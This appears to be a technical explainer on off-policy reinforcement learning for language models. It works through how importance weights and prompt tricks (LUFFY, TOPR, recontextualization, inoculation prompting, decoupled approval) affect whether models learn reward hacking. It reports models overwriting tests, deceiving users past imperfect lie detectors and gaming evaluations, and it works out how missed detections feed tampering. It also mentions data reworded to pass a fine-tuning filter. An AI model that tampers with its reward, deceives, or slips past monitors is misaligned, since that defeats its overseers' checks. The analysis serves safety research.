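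A rare exploit might not lower the effective sample size enough to trigger a refresh. In a batch of 256 responses with 500 tokens each, if one tampering token has a ratio of 100 and every other token has a ratio of 1, the effective sample size is still about 93% of the batch. Most batches from Log B contain no tampering, so the exploit would not affect their effective sample size. A developer could measure tampering more directly by sampling a few responses from the current learner. About five of 50 fresh rollouts from Log B's learner would contain tampering, whereas 50 rollouts from the old sampler would have a 95% chance of containing none.

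## LUFFY and TOPR: methods that raise the weight of improbable logged actions

The methods for stale data mostly reduce the influence of tokens on which the learner and the sampling policy disagree. Some developers want the opposite, because a learner can gain the most from actions it would almost never take. If all eight of its attempts at a problem fail, GRPO gives each attempt an advantage of zero and the learner gets no update. The learner could train on a stronger model's solution instead, but exact importance weights would give that solution almost no influence. If the solution contains ten steps that the stronger model writes almost every time and the learner writes one time in a thousand, the weight of the whole solution is about 10⁻³⁰.

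That weight is correct in that the learner would hardly ever earn the reward this way by itself. Two methods from 2025, LUFFY and TOPR, deliberately raise it so that the learner picks up such steps sooner. Their developers tested them on mathematics problems and did not measure tampering, so the effects on tampering described here are calculated from the running example.

### One outside solution in every group

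LUFFY comes from Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*. For each problem, the learner samples seven responses, and an eighth comes from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. The advantage is the reward minus the mean of the mixed group, without division by the standard deviation. Yan and colleagues kept only outside solutions whose final answer a checker had accepted, so the eighth response always earns a reward of 1. If k of the learner's own seven responses succeed, the outside solution's advantage is

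1 − (1 + k)/8 = (7 − k)/8

This is 0.875 when the learner fails every time and zero when it always succeeds. The learner therefore imitates DeepSeek-R1 mainly on problems it cannot yet solve.

LUFFY weights each token separately, which would normally require DeepSeek-R1's probability for every token. Yan and colleagues set all of these probabilities to 1, which lets them use existing collections of solutions and avoids the problem that the two models split text into different tokens. The importance ratio is then the learner's own probability, π. They also don't clip the outside tokens, although PPO's rule would not have removed any of them, because these tokens are rewarded and π never exceeds the upper bound.

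With π as the weight, tokens that the learner already favors dominate the update. In training, the learner's responses quickly became less varied, and it neglected the unfamiliar tokens that Yan and colleagues most wanted it to learn. They therefore replaced π in the objective with

f(π) = π/(π + γ), with γ = 0.1

They call this policy shaping. The gradient of f(π) is f′(π)∇π, and ∇π = π∇log π, so the factor on the log-probability gradient becomes

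f′(π)π = γπ/(π + γ)²

| Learner's probability of the token | Factor without shaping | Factor with shaping |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.00001 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0098 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

A token with probability 0.9 counts 900 times as much as one with probability 0.001 without shaping, but only about nine times as much with it. Shaping raises the factor for tokens with probabilities below about 0.22 and lowers it for the rest. It raises the factor by at most tenfold, so a token that the learner would write once in a million times still has almost no effect.

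### LUFFY's results and a corrected baseline

Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 500 steps and averaged its scores on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Own responses only | 45.5 |
| Own responses, with shaping | 42.0 |
| Own responses, no clipping | 44.9 |
| Mixed groups | 44.4 |
| Mixed groups, with shaping | 47.8 |
| Mixed groups, with shaping and no clipping (LUFFY) | 50.1 |

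Adding outside solutions helped only after the researchers also shaped the weights. The last step in the table removes clipping from the learner's own responses too. A rare exploit that the learner samples itself would then keep its gradient even after its ratio passes the upper bound.

On a harder set of problems, the rewards of Llama-3.1-8B fell to zero with ordinary training, in which it learned only from its own responses, but rose steadily with LUFFY.

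Later work contradicted the comparison with imitation. Yan and colleagues reported 48.2 for a model that imitated DeepSeek-R1's solutions before reinforcement learning. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, traced weak results of this kind mainly to a bug in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. During the imitation stage, the bug let only the first part of each batch's gradient reach the optimizer. With this bug and a smaller one fixed, imitation followed by reinforcement learning scored 57.0, and imitation alone scored 52.2.

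The DeepSpeed bug did not affect LUFFY's own training, but LUFFY scored only 46.3 when Limozin and colleagues reran it, compared with the published 50.1. That difference is larger than either of the last two steps in the ablation, so the benefit of shaping is uncertain. A developer might reasonably return to imitation followed by reinforcement learning, but the Countdown-Code models learned to overwrite their tests through the same procedure.

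### Shaping on Log A

LUFFY's rule is fairly mild on Log A. A tampering episode in that log has an exact ratio of 0.01. Setting μ to 1 lowers the weight to 0.001, and shaping raises it to 0.0098. With the log's mean reward as the baseline, the average gradient toward tampering is 0.0080, compared with 0.0090 under exact weights and 0.81 without weights.

This near agreement depends on Log A's numbers. For an action that the learner rarely takes, LUFFY's shaped weight is about 10μ times the exact one. It is therefore about ten times too large if the teacher tampers almost every time in some situation, and about a tenth of the exact weight if the teacher tampers one time in a hundred.

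Shaping also reduces the weight of honest work in Log A from 1.11 to 0.083, so tampering counts about 13 times as much relative to honest work as it would under exact weights. The weights' proportions matter more than their overall size because Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, rescales gradients.

Yan and colleagues compared each trained model's responses with those of the teacher, DeepSeek-R1, using BLEU, which scores overlap in word sequences from 0 to 100. Training on the learner's own responses gave 8.8, LUFFY 44.8 and plain imitation 57.5. BLEU measures wording rather than the decision to tamper, but a learner that copies so much of a teacher's reasoning could plausibly copy its exploits too.

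### TOPR's asymmetric rule

Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, treat rewarded and penalized responses differently. With μ as the policy that generated the response, TOPR uses these weights:

- 1, if the reward is zero or positive
- min(π/μ, 1), if the reward is negative

TOPR computes the importance ratio over the whole response. A rewarded response gets the same update as in supervised fine-tuning, however improbable it is under the learner's policy. A penalized response gets a truncated importance weight, as in V-trace.

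Without that weight, penalties can destabilize training. The unweighted update for a penalized response lowers log π, which has no lower limit. In Log A, if tampering has a reward of −10, the unweighted gradient is −0.99 no matter how rarely the learner tampers. With a step size of 0.1, the logit falls by about 0.1 at every step, even after tampering has become practically impossible. This does no harm in the two-action example, where the probability can only go to honest work, but in a language model the same parameters affect all responses, and the probability can move to malformed text. TOPR avoids this because the penalty's weight shrinks along with π. With TOPR on Log A, halving the learner's tampering rate of 0.1% would take about 900 steps.

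The table gives the average gradient toward tampering, with the log's mean reward as the baseline.

| Log and reward for tampering | Exact weights | No weights | TOPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log A, 10 | 0.0090 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Log A, −10 | −0.011 | −0.99 | −0.011 |
| Log B, 10 | 0.81 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Log B, −10 | −0.99 | −0.011 | −0.011 |

On Log A, TOPR reinforces rewarded tampering with the full unweighted update, but it discourages penalized tampering only by the small amount that exact weights would give. On Log B, its updates are as weak as V-trace's for both rewarded and penalized tampering. ASPO's reversed ratios would reinforce rewarded tampering on Log A even more strongly than TOPR does.

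This asymmetry makes TOPR sensitive to tampering that a monitor misses. The unreliable monitor from the PPO example catches and penalizes 80% of the tampering in Log A. Tampering then loses reward on average, but TOPR's gradient toward it is 0.185, about 150 times PPO's. The learner's tampering rate would rise from 0.1% to 1% in about 150 steps and settle near 2.2%, where the penalized episodes have regained enough weight to balance the missed ones. PPO's learner would end up tampering more often, but only after thousands of steps. The monitor would have to catch about 99% of tampering to turn TOPR's learner away from it at the start, compared with 91% for PPO.

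Long responses worsen the imbalance because small differences per token can shrink a penalty's weight to almost nothing, while a reward keeps a weight of 1.

### TOPR's experiments

Le Roux and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The model generated 16 solutions to each training problem and was then trained on them in a single pass, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. As the learner moved away from the model that had generated the solutions, unweighted REINFORCE first improved and then collapsed, and by the end most of its responses were malformed. PPO stopped improving because most samples had moved outside its clipping range. TOPR kept improving and reached the highest accuracy. It also did better when trained on both correct and wrong solutions than on correct ones alone, so the penalized responses helped.

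The comparison between TOPR and other importance weights was closer. Truncating the weights of both rewarded and penalized responses gave a slightly higher peak accuracy than TOPR. TOPR did better when correct solutions made up a small share of the data. The many penalties then lowered the probability of correct solutions too, and the learner recovered only when rewarded responses kept their full weight. Untruncated weights performed about as well as TOPR in the default setup, which limited the size of each gradient. With a much looser limit and 60% wrong solutions, training with untruncated weights raised the share of invalid responses from 12% to 31%.

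For later rounds of training, the researchers chose data by a method they named Anna Karenina sampling. For each problem, they kept the first correct solution out of 64 and filled the rest of the batch with wrong ones. This raised accuracy on GSM8K to 79.6%, compared with 75.4% for random selection. In an environment that allowed tampering, the one success kept for a hard problem might well be an exploit, and TOPR would give it full weight. If honest success and tampering were equally rare on that problem, the chance of keeping an exploit would be one half.

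In all these experiments, μ was the learner as it stood at the start of each round. Le Roux and colleagues left training on a different model's data to future work and expected it to cause numerical difficulties. Their results therefore do not cover a case like Log A, where μ already tampered a hundred times as often as the learner when training began.

### Hints and short outside prefixes

Outside help can also take the form of a hint. In *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models*, Nath, Lau and colleagues (2025) let the learner try each problem alone. If every attempt failed, it tried again with a hint that GPT-4o had written from a reference solution. The aim was to make the learner produce the successful responses without the hint, so they weighted each token by

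π(token | problem) / π_old(token | problem and hint)

The denominator of each ratio is the response's probability under the prompt used to generate it, including the hint. When Nath and colleagues used the probability under the prompt without the hint, training became unstable. With that denominator, every ratio starts at 1, so the hinted responses enter the update with no correction for the hint.

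With the correct denominator, PPO's clipping made training diverge after about 50 steps, so the researchers removed it. They think clipping had inflated the small ratios that hinted responses tend to have. Another possible cause is that, at such small ratios, PPO's rule would have dropped the failed responses from the update and kept the successful ones.

On seven mathematics benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51.0% with the method and 49.3% with ordinary GRPO, and a 32-billion-parameter model averaged 56.3% and 52.9%. Giving hints on every problem lowered the smaller model's average to 41.0%. If a hint raised the chance of tampering from 0.1% to 10%, the hinted responses would resemble Log A, and the decision to tamper would get a weight of 0.01 from the ratio. Nath and colleagues also use a LUFFY-inspired reshaping of the ratios, which would raise that weight relative to the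 weights of more probable tokens.

Two methods from 2026 reuse only part of an existing response. Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, found that training directly on very improbable solutions was often unstable, even with importance weights. Their method, PrefixRL, appends the opening of a successful solution to the problem and has the learner finish the solution. Only the learner's continuation contributes to the gradient. On hard problems, PrefixRL's final training accuracy was more than three times that of a model that first imitated the solutions.

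If such an opening started an exploit, PrefixRL would train the learner to finish it but not directly to start it. The learner may still learn to start it indirectly. Setlur and colleagues found that training on problems with an opening also improved performance on the same problems without one, because the same parameters produce the responses in both cases. They also prove that adding the openings does not change which policy is best, provided the openings come from correct solutions that an optimal policy could produce. In their proof, "correct" means that the solution earned the reward, so a run that overwrote its tests would qualify, and the best policy by that measure could tamper.

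Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes 8 Tokens*, instead put the gradient on the outside text. After the learner has written 50 tokens of a solution, a weaker model proposes the next eight. The learner then completes the solution, and the final reward determines the update for those eight tokens alone. Their method, W2SPO, gives each proposal a weight of

min(2, exp(0.02 × d))

where d is the learner's log-probability of the eight tokens minus the weaker model's, limited to between −30 and 30. The weight therefore never falls below 0.55, however improbable the proposal is for the learner. A ratio of 0.01 becomes a weight of 0.91.

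In the two-decision exploit, where the outside model starts tampering in one episode out of ten and the learner in one out of a thousand, this gives a gradient toward starting of about 0.075 before normalization, compared with the exact value of 0.0009. The learner gets no direct training on finishing the exploit, because it wrote that part itself and the update leaves it out.

W2SPO solved 64.2% of 1,763 mathematics problems, compared with 62.3% for GRPO with the same number of samples. It solved 62.6% without the weights and 61.9% when the learner proposed all the branches itself. These differences are small, but W2SPO trained about 3.5 times as fast as GRPO.

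### Tampering depends on the reward and the filter

All these rules compute weights from probabilities and rewards. A lemma that completes a proof gets the same weight as a command that overwrites a test if the learner assigns them the same low probability and both earn the same reward. What the learner picks up therefore depends on what the reward measures and which episodes remain in the log.

The mathematics data gave the teacher, DeepSeek-R1, little opportunity to tamper, since there were no tests to overwrite. LUFFY's reward compares the final answer with a reference answer, which Yan and colleagues say largely avoids reward hacking. A coding version of LUFFY would be riskier if it selected solutions using tests that the teacher could edit. Suppose the teacher solves 5% of a set of hard tasks honestly, tampers on 1% and fails the rest. Keeping only the solutions that pass raises the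 share of tampering from 1% of all attempts to 17% of those kept. The learner's own attempts also mostly fail on these tasks, so LUFFY would give the outside solutions their largest advantage.

A separate detector can remove tampering episodes before training, but under TOPR the detector must be very accurate. If it removes 99% of the tampering episodes from Log A, about 0.11% of the remaining episodes contain tampering. TOPR's gradient toward tampering is then 0.010, slightly more than exact weights give on the unfiltered log. On the filtered log, exact weights computed from the logged probabilities would reduce the gradient to about 0.0001. If the developer instead keeps the detected episodes and gives them a reward of −10, TOPR's gradient is −0.0007, close to zero.

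## Recontextualization: sampling under one prompt and training under another

When a model writes a response with a hint and then trains on it without the hint, the behavior policy μ is the learner itself under a different prompt. Recontextualization uses the same arrangement for another purpose. Ariana Azarbal and colleagues developed it in 2025 to keep a model from learning misbehavior that a flawed reward pays for. To prevent deception, for example, the procedure is:

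1. Add an instruction to be honest to the prompt, and sample responses.
2. Score the responses with the usual reward function.
3. Replace the instruction with one to lie to the user, and update the model as if it had written the responses to this second prompt.
4. Repeat with new samples.

The developer can leave out either instruction, as long as the training prompt is more permissive than the sampling prompt. Training on a well-behaved response then teaches the model to behave well even when the prompt invites bad behavior, and a bad response is reinforced only as an answer to a prompt that allowed it.

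Inoculation prompting, a related method, uses the permissive instruction for both sampling and training and removes it only at deployment. Its first tests used supervised fine-tuning, where the responses already exist and only the training prompt changes. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) added requests for behavior such as writing code that works only on the provided test cases. Prompts that elicited the behavior more strongly before training protected against it better. In a separate paper, also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan and colleagues, who proposed the method's name, trained a model on responses that were always in Spanish and in capitals. After training with an instruction to speak Spanish, the model wrote in capitals but still answered in English.

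Anthropic lists several limits of the method. The developer must know the unwanted behavior in advance, and training for more epochs sometimes weakens the protection. In some cases, the model also became more willing to comply with harmful requests. Anthropic has still used inoculation on Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, according to its risk reports (cited in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, 2026).

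### The ratio between the two prompts

Let g(x) be a task with the discouraging instruction and t(x) the same task with the permissive one. The importance ratio of a response y is

π(y | t(x)) / π_old(y | g(x))

A developer can compute this ratio exactly, because both probabilities come from the same model. For responses written with a hint, *Beacon* (2026) uses the same token-by-token ratio as Nath and colleagues. *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) explains that such a correction optimizes the model's performance on the original prompt, without the guidance. That is the right target for hints, since the model will have to work without them.

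In recontextualization, the same ratio would restore the gradient of expected reward under the permissive prompt. Inoculation prompting already provides that gradient without correction. Exact weighting would therefore cancel the average effect of the discouraging instruction, and the only remaining difference from inoculation prompting would be extra noise.

If the model tampers in 0.1% of responses under the discouraging prompt and in 10% under the permissive one, the data is the same as Log B. Leaving out the ratio then shrinks the push toward rewarded tampering from 0.81 to 0.009, because the exploit is rare under the discouraging prompt and the update no longer corrects for that. Penalties shrink by the same factor, so a monitor that catches the exploit has less effect too. Keeping the ratio but adding PPO's clipping would remove nearly all of the push toward rewarded tampering and leave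 the penalties at full strength.

Azarbal's team advises against using the ratio between the prompts because, in their first GRPO experiment, the ratios often fell outside the clipping range, so many responses contributed nothing to the update. This limited learning in general, which happened to help. Standard training with artificially skewed ratios did about as well, as did recontextualization with random prompts. The team warns that the same effect could hold back learning on harder tasks. They now recommend using the training prompt in both the numerator and the denominator, so that the ratio starts at 1.

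This is the same arithmetic as recomputing the denominator for stale rollouts, which removed the learner's protection when the old policy tampered more often. Here the arithmetic helps because the sampling policy tampers less often than the learner. Reversing the prompts gives Log A, where the unweighted push is 0.81 instead of 0.009. Azarbal's team found that sampling under an encouraging prompt and training without it did strongly induce misbehavior.

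### Evaluation gaming and best-of-50 selection

The team's own experiments involve flawed rewards, not tampering. In the first, users asked for a piece of work and named a crude measure of quality, such as length or the presence of certain keywords. GPT-4.1-mini wrote 50 responses to each request, a judge picked the one that scored best on the crude measure, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the chosen responses. They repeated the training with five seeds and had another judge rate, from 0 to 10, how much the resulting models gamed the measure.

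Gaming increased whenever the sampling and training prompts were the same, even if both encouraged it. It decreased when the training prompt was the more permissive one. A general invitation to overfit to the evaluation criteria worked better than one that named the specific trick. (The invitation began with "For fun", because OpenAI's fine-tuning service otherwise blocked the data.)

The running example gives a similar pattern. Suppose the model tampers in 0.1% of responses under a discouraging prompt, 1% under a neutral one and 10% under a permissive one, and the judge picks a tampering response whenever there is one. If a share m of the picks are tampering responses, fine-tuning gives a gradient of m − π, where π is the tampering rate under the training prompt.

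| Sampling prompt | Training prompt | Tampering among the picks | Gradient toward tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Neutral | 39.5% | 0.385 |
| Permissive | Permissive | 99.5% | 0.895 |
| Discouraging | Neutral | 4.9% | 0.039 |
| Discouraging | Permissive | 4.9% | −0.051 |
| Neutral | Permissive | 39.5% | 0.295 |

The gradient is negative only if the training prompt elicits tampering more often than it appears among the picks. With neutral sampling, the permissive prompt would have to elicit it more than 39.5% of the time. This fits what Wichers and colleagues found, that prompts protect better when they strongly elicit the behavior.

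In a second experiment, the reward was the number of tests passed on short Python problems, and one of the three visible tests was always wrong. The best results came from sampling with an instruction not to hard-code tests and training with an instruction to do anything to pass them. Recontextualization also improved behavior when training used one response per problem, with no selection by reward. In the running example, the gradient would then be 0.001 − 0.1 = −0.099, so imitating the better-behaved samples is enough to produce the effect.

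GRPO removes this imitation term by subtracting the group's mean reward. If the exploit is rewarded, recontextualization under GRPO can only slow its growth, unless what the model learns from other responses outweighs the exploit's effect on the shared parameters.

### Deception under GRPO

The GRPO experiment trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write emails in situations where it could deceive the user. A lie detector that caught 70% of lies helped label the training data for the reward model. Undetected lies scored 2, truthful responses 1 and detected lies −1. Lies therefore scored −0.1 on average, less than truthful responses, but the model could increase its reward by learning which lies escape detection.

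After about 300 steps, every recontextualized model had a higher true reward, which counts deceptive responses as zero, than the models sampled and trained under a single prompt. One of those single-prompt models used the instruction to lie for both sampling and training, the counterpart of inoculation prompting. A stronger penalty for moving away from the original model could also prevent deception, but it held back the training reward more than recontextualization did. Under neutral prompts, recontextualized models were less deceptive than models from standard training, but not less deceptive than the original model.

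These runs used the ratio between the prompts, so they are weak evidence that the meaning of the instructions caused the improvement. The team still concluded that their meaning matters to some extent.

Recontextualization had a cost when the detector caught 95% of lies and standard training already reduced deception.

| Model | Deception rate | Training reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 11.2% | 0.90 | 0.92 |
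| Standard training | 4.4% | 1.97 | 1.90 |
| Sampled neutrally, trained with the instruction to lie | 6.0% | 1.81 | 1.71 |

When a reader pointed to these results, Azarbal replied that the team had never claimed recontextualization couldn't hurt learning, only that it leaves more room for reward to rise than a penalty strong enough to prevent the misbehavior.

The method may also weaken instruction following. When GRPO began, only 25% of responses were deceptive, but the model trained on every response as a reply to an instruction to lie. In a separate experiment, recontextualization reduced sycophancy without loss of quality, but a Qwen3-8B model scored between 55.4 and 55.5 on IFEval, which tests whether models follow precise instructions, compared with 57.6 after standard training.

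### Mallen and Azarbal on what the update can attribute

Alex Mallen, who co-wrote Wichers and colleagues' paper, suggested that recontextualization may tie an exploit to the permissive prompt less well than inoculation does. When a prompt invites a model to exploit a flaw and the model does so, the invitation probably contributed. Training can then reinforce the exploit by strengthening the model's response to the invitation, so removing the invitation removes much of the exploit. In recontextualization, the model found the exploit without an invitation.

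Azarbal questioned how this could work. Without importance weights, the update for a response is its advantage times ∇log π(y | t(x)), which does not contain the sampling prompt. Azarbal concluded that the update contains no information about that prompt beyond what is in the response text.

Mallen agreed and restated the argument in terms of the sampled text, which may contain different exploits under the two prompts. If the permissive prompt already favors exploit A, training on A under that prompt can strengthen the link between them. If the discouraging prompt produced exploit B, the permissive prompt may not make B any more likely, so training on B under the permissive prompt is more likely to raise the model's general tendency to use it. Azarbal accepted this as a clear account of why inoculation might work better in on-policy training.

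Azarbal is right about the gradient. Mallen's revised argument is compatible with that, but it holds only if the prompts produce different texts. If the exploit is always the same few lines that overwrite a test function, the update has the same direction whichever prompt produced them. The sampling prompt then affects only how often the exploit appears and how large its advantage is.

A simple model gives a rough idea of how much different exploits could matter. Let an exploit's log-odds be w without the permissive prompt and w + ab with it, where a is the strength of the model's response to the permission and b is the link from that response to this exploit. A gradient step with the prompt changes w, a and b in the proportions 1 : b : a. Suppose two exploits, A and B, both start at a rate of 0.1% without the prompt. For A, a and b are both 2.17, so the prompt raises its rate to 10%. For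 B, a is 2.17 but b is zero, so the prompt makes no difference at first.

If training under the permissive prompt raises the rate of either exploit to 99%, the rate without the prompt ends at 0.15% for A and 0.30% for B. B carries over more to the unprompted case, as Mallen expects, but most of the change still depends on the prompt, because training creates the missing link between the prompt and the exploit. A real network could behave quite differently.

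The available experiments do not favor Mallen's conclusion. Mallen expected general prompts to work poorly outside on-policy training, but the general invitation did best in the evaluation-gaming experiment. In that experiment, using the encouraging prompt for sampling as well as training made gaming worse. Azarbal's explanation is that an instruction to misbehave produces more misbehavior to reinforce, which offsets some of the protection. None of these experiments compares the two methods at an equal number of rewarded exploits, which a test of Mallen's mechanism would require.

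Another participant in the discussion was concerned that a model that exploits a flaw after being told not to may reason that it knows this is forbidden and will do it anyway, and that training on such reasoning could generalize worse than training on an exploit the prompt had requested. This falls within Azarbal's exception for the text itself, which can matter a great deal, since the reversed arrangement produced a reward hacker even with perfect labels. Azarbal thinks suspicious reasoning in the responses probably carried over part of the behavior, along with less visible traces of the sampling prompt. The recontextualization experiments on gaming and deception used models not trained for long reasoning, so they hardly test this concern.

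As a compromise, Mallen also proposed sampling without the permissive prompt but rejecting responses that are too improbable under it. This amounts to a lower limit on the importance ratio. It would remove exploits that the permissive prompt makes less likely but keep those in Log B, whose ratio is 100.

### Behavior that depends on any added prompt

Inoculation may appear to work partly because the model learns to behave differently whenever a fixed training prompt is present, which has little to do with permission. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* cites Riché and Warncke for this explanation. They reexamined seven fine-tuning setups and found that training with an irrelevant sentence, such as a fact about Venus, could also suppress a trait once they removed the sentence. In several setups, the inoculation prompt suppressed the wanted trait as well as the unwanted one. Using thousands of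 rephrasings of the prompt restored much of the wanted trait, but often some of the unwanted one too. Riché and Warncke still think that inoculation, when it works well, mainly acts on the unwanted trait.

Exploit B in the simple model shows how this can happen. It starts with no link to the prompt, as it would under an irrelevant sentence, but training creates one. A useful skill learned under the same fixed prompt could become linked to that prompt in the same way.

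Recontextualization with irrelevant prompts did not work in the evaluation-gaming experiment, but Azarbal mentions a couple of other settings where irrelevant prompts gave results similar to those of relevant ones.

A behavior tied to one prompt can return under prompts that resemble it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned models on data such as insecure code, which can make a model misbehave well outside coding. Models trained with an inoculation prompt looked normal on standard questions but misbehaved when a system prompt resembled the inoculation prompt, even if it had the opposite meaning. The effect was weaker but still present when the model itself had generated the training responses. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, found that similar wording only partly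 predicts which prompts bring the behavior back. Prompts are more likely to do so if they produce internal activations like those of the inoculation prompt.

In some reinforcement learning runs, models behave very differently with and without the training prompt. Khalifa and colleagues added a sentence to the Countdown-Code prompt during training saying that the test would pass perfectly. Two Qwen models exploited the environment in nearly all responses with the sentence and almost never without it. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used a judge that rewarded dangerous answers by design. Inoculation prompting confined much of the dangerous behavior to the training prompt, and so did first teaching the model a made-up word for a quarantined mode. We can't tell from either result how much of the difference came from the prompt's meaning.

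### Penalties, screening and inoculation against test overwriting

Inoculation was less reliable in an experiment with real tampering. *Steering RL Training* (December 2025) describes GRPO runs in which Qwen3-4B solved programming problems and could overwrite the function that ran the tests. Before training, the model overwrote the function or tried to in 0.09% of responses, which is about one attempt every four steps at 256 responses per step. Every run without an intervention learned the exploit, typically within 80 to 100 steps, and the trained models tampered successfully without a correct solution in about 79% of evaluation responses.

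The experiments compared three remedies, with three 200-step runs per setup. A penalty subtracted the value of a correct answer from the reward of any response that a monitor flagged. Screening removed flagged responses from the update. Inoculation added a system prompt encouraging the exploit during training and removed the prompt for evaluation.

With a perfect monitor, the penalty kept successful tampering at about 0% and screening kept it at 0.9%. Both gave better coding performance than training in an environment without the loophole. Screening was slightly weaker because the model could still earn reward for correct solutions that came with an overwritten test, and this behavior became more common. The penalty also discouraged related behavior because flagged responses contributed negatively to the update, instead of being ignored as they were under screening.

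Results for inoculation varied widely between runs. In some, the model rarely tampered once the prompt was removed, while in others it had learned the exploit almost completely. The prompt that explained the loophole in detail was the most protective, but it also reduced coding performance the most. However, inoculation needs no monitor, whereas penalties and screening both reduced coding performance when the monitor was less accurate.

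*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, presented at ICLR 2026, reports a closely related comparison of penalties and inoculation. It adds a medical conversation task that partly rewards sycophancy, so a sycophantic model exploits a flawed reward but does not tamper with it. The best interventions matched the performance of models trained without a loophole and did not significantly increase reward hacking. Results differed greatly between runs.

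Neither comparison includes recontextualization, although Azarbal has expressed interest in testing it in the test-overwriting environment. If a discouraging prompt cut the initial tampering rate to a tenth, the model would make only about five attempts in 200 steps, as long as the rate did not rise. A test could compare inoculation with recontextualization, with and without the ratio between the prompts. It could measure tampering under a neutral prompt after each run had rewarded the same number of exploits.

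## REALab and MCVL: tampering experiments where the correction is changed or absent

The test-overwriting experiments involved real tampering but did not compare different importance weights. Researchers at DeepMind made such a comparison in 2020, in simulated worlds where an agent could alter its own feedback. One of their algorithms learned to avoid tampering when it used an importance correction, but usually learned to tamper without one. MCVL, a method from 2026, is designed for algorithms that use no importance ratios.

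### Feedback stored in two blocks

In most simulators, the reward reaches the learning algorithm through a channel that the agent cannot affect. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato et al., 2020) removes this channel from a three-dimensional game world. Instead, a program acting as the supervisor writes each piece of feedback into a register made of two movable blocks, whose distance apart along one axis encodes a number.

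The program writes a value by placing the offset block that distance from the base block's original position. The agent reads the value as the current distance between the two blocks. If the agent has pushed the base block 20 units away from the offset block, a feedback of 1 reads as 21, and every later value is also 20 too high. Pushing the offset block changes only the current reading, because the next write repositions that block.

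In the main task, Unlock Door, the agent collects small apples worth 1 each. It can also step on a sensor that opens a door to a large apple, which is worth 10 and ends the episode. An episode counts as tampering if the value written and the value read ever differ by more than 10. This measure includes accidents, since Kumar and colleagues know of no principled way to separate deliberate tampering from careless handling of the blocks. They had to adjust the distance between the registers and the apples, because agents did not discover tampering when it was too large.

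### Acting on one draw and learning from another

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) trained agents in this world on approval instead of reward. Approval is a supervisor's rating of an action. The rating accounts for the action's long-term consequences, so the agent only has to maximize the rating at the current step.

In ordinary approval training, the agent receives a rating for the action it takes, so an action that moves a register block inflates its own rating. In decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one of them, a, and asks the supervisor to rate the other, the query k. The update changes only the probability of k. A tampering action still inflates the rating, but the inflated rating reinforces whichever action the agent queried.

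The proof that this removes the incentive assumes that corruption shifts the ratings of all queries equally. Let δ(k) be the true approval of the query and c the shift caused by the action taken. The expected update is then

E[(δ(k) + c) ∇log π(k)] = E[δ(k) ∇log π(k)] + E[c] × E[∇log π(k)]

The second term splits into a product because a and k are independent. The last factor of that product is zero, as in the argument for subtracting a baseline, so only the gradient of true approval remains.

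The running example fits this setting if the supervisor's true approval is 1 for honest work and 0 for tampering, and a tampering action adds 10 to the rating. With ordinary approval training, honest work earns 1 and tampering earns 10, as before. The table shows decoupled approval for a learner that tampers 10% of the time.

| Action taken | Query | Probability | Rating | Contribution to the gradient toward tampering |
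|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering | Tampering | 0.01 | 10 | 0.090 |
| Tampering | Honest work | 0.09 | 11 | −0.099 |
| Honest work | Tampering | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest work | Honest work | 0.81 | 1 | −0.081 |

The total is −0.09, compared with 0.81 when the agent gets ratings of its own actions.

This cancellation requires the query to come from the policy being updated. If another policy μ draws both the action and the query, the average of ∇log π(k) is μ − π instead of zero, and the corruption contributes 10μ(μ − π). For Log A this is 0.099, which far outweighs the −0.0009 from true approval, so the learner moves toward tampering. Weighting each sample by π(k)/μ(k) restores the correct gradient of −0.001. The weight can omit the action's ratio because the average corruption is the same for every query.

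### How the omitted correction leads to tampering

The Q-learning version of decoupled approval keeps an estimate Q(k) of the rating for each possible query in each state. After a rating arrives, the algorithm updates the estimate:

Q(k) ← (1 − α) Q(k) + α × rating

The agent usually takes and queries the action with the highest Q, but sometimes explores. Some queries are therefore much more common than others, so the algorithm divides the learning rate α by the probability of the query. For the same error, a query with a probability of 5% moves its estimate 19 times as far as one with a probability of 95%, so both estimates move at the same rate on average.

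In Appendix D of their paper, Uesato and colleagues remove this division in a small world with two actions. Its numbers are those of the running example: a true approval of 1 or 0 and a corruption of 10. To follow the dynamics, suppose the agent always chooses its preferred action 95% of the time and the other 5%, separately for action and query. (In the paper's experiment, exploration decreases over time.)

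| | Agent prefers tampering | Agent prefers honest work |
|---|---|---|
| Average corruption | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Average rating of a tampering query | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Average rating of an honest query | 10.5 | 1.5 |
| Share of queries about honest work | 5% | 95% |

Without the correction, training goes through a cycle:

1. The agent prefers tampering, so Q(tampering) settles near 9.5. Honest queries get higher ratings, but they are rare, so Q(honest) rises slowly.
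2. Q(honest) passes Q(tampering), and the agent switches to honest work. The corruption mostly disappears.
3. Honest queries now get a rating of about 1.5. Because the agent makes them 95% of the time, Q(honest) falls quickly. Q(tampering) barely changes, because the agent rarely queries tampering.
4. Tampering has the higher estimate again, and the agent returns to it.

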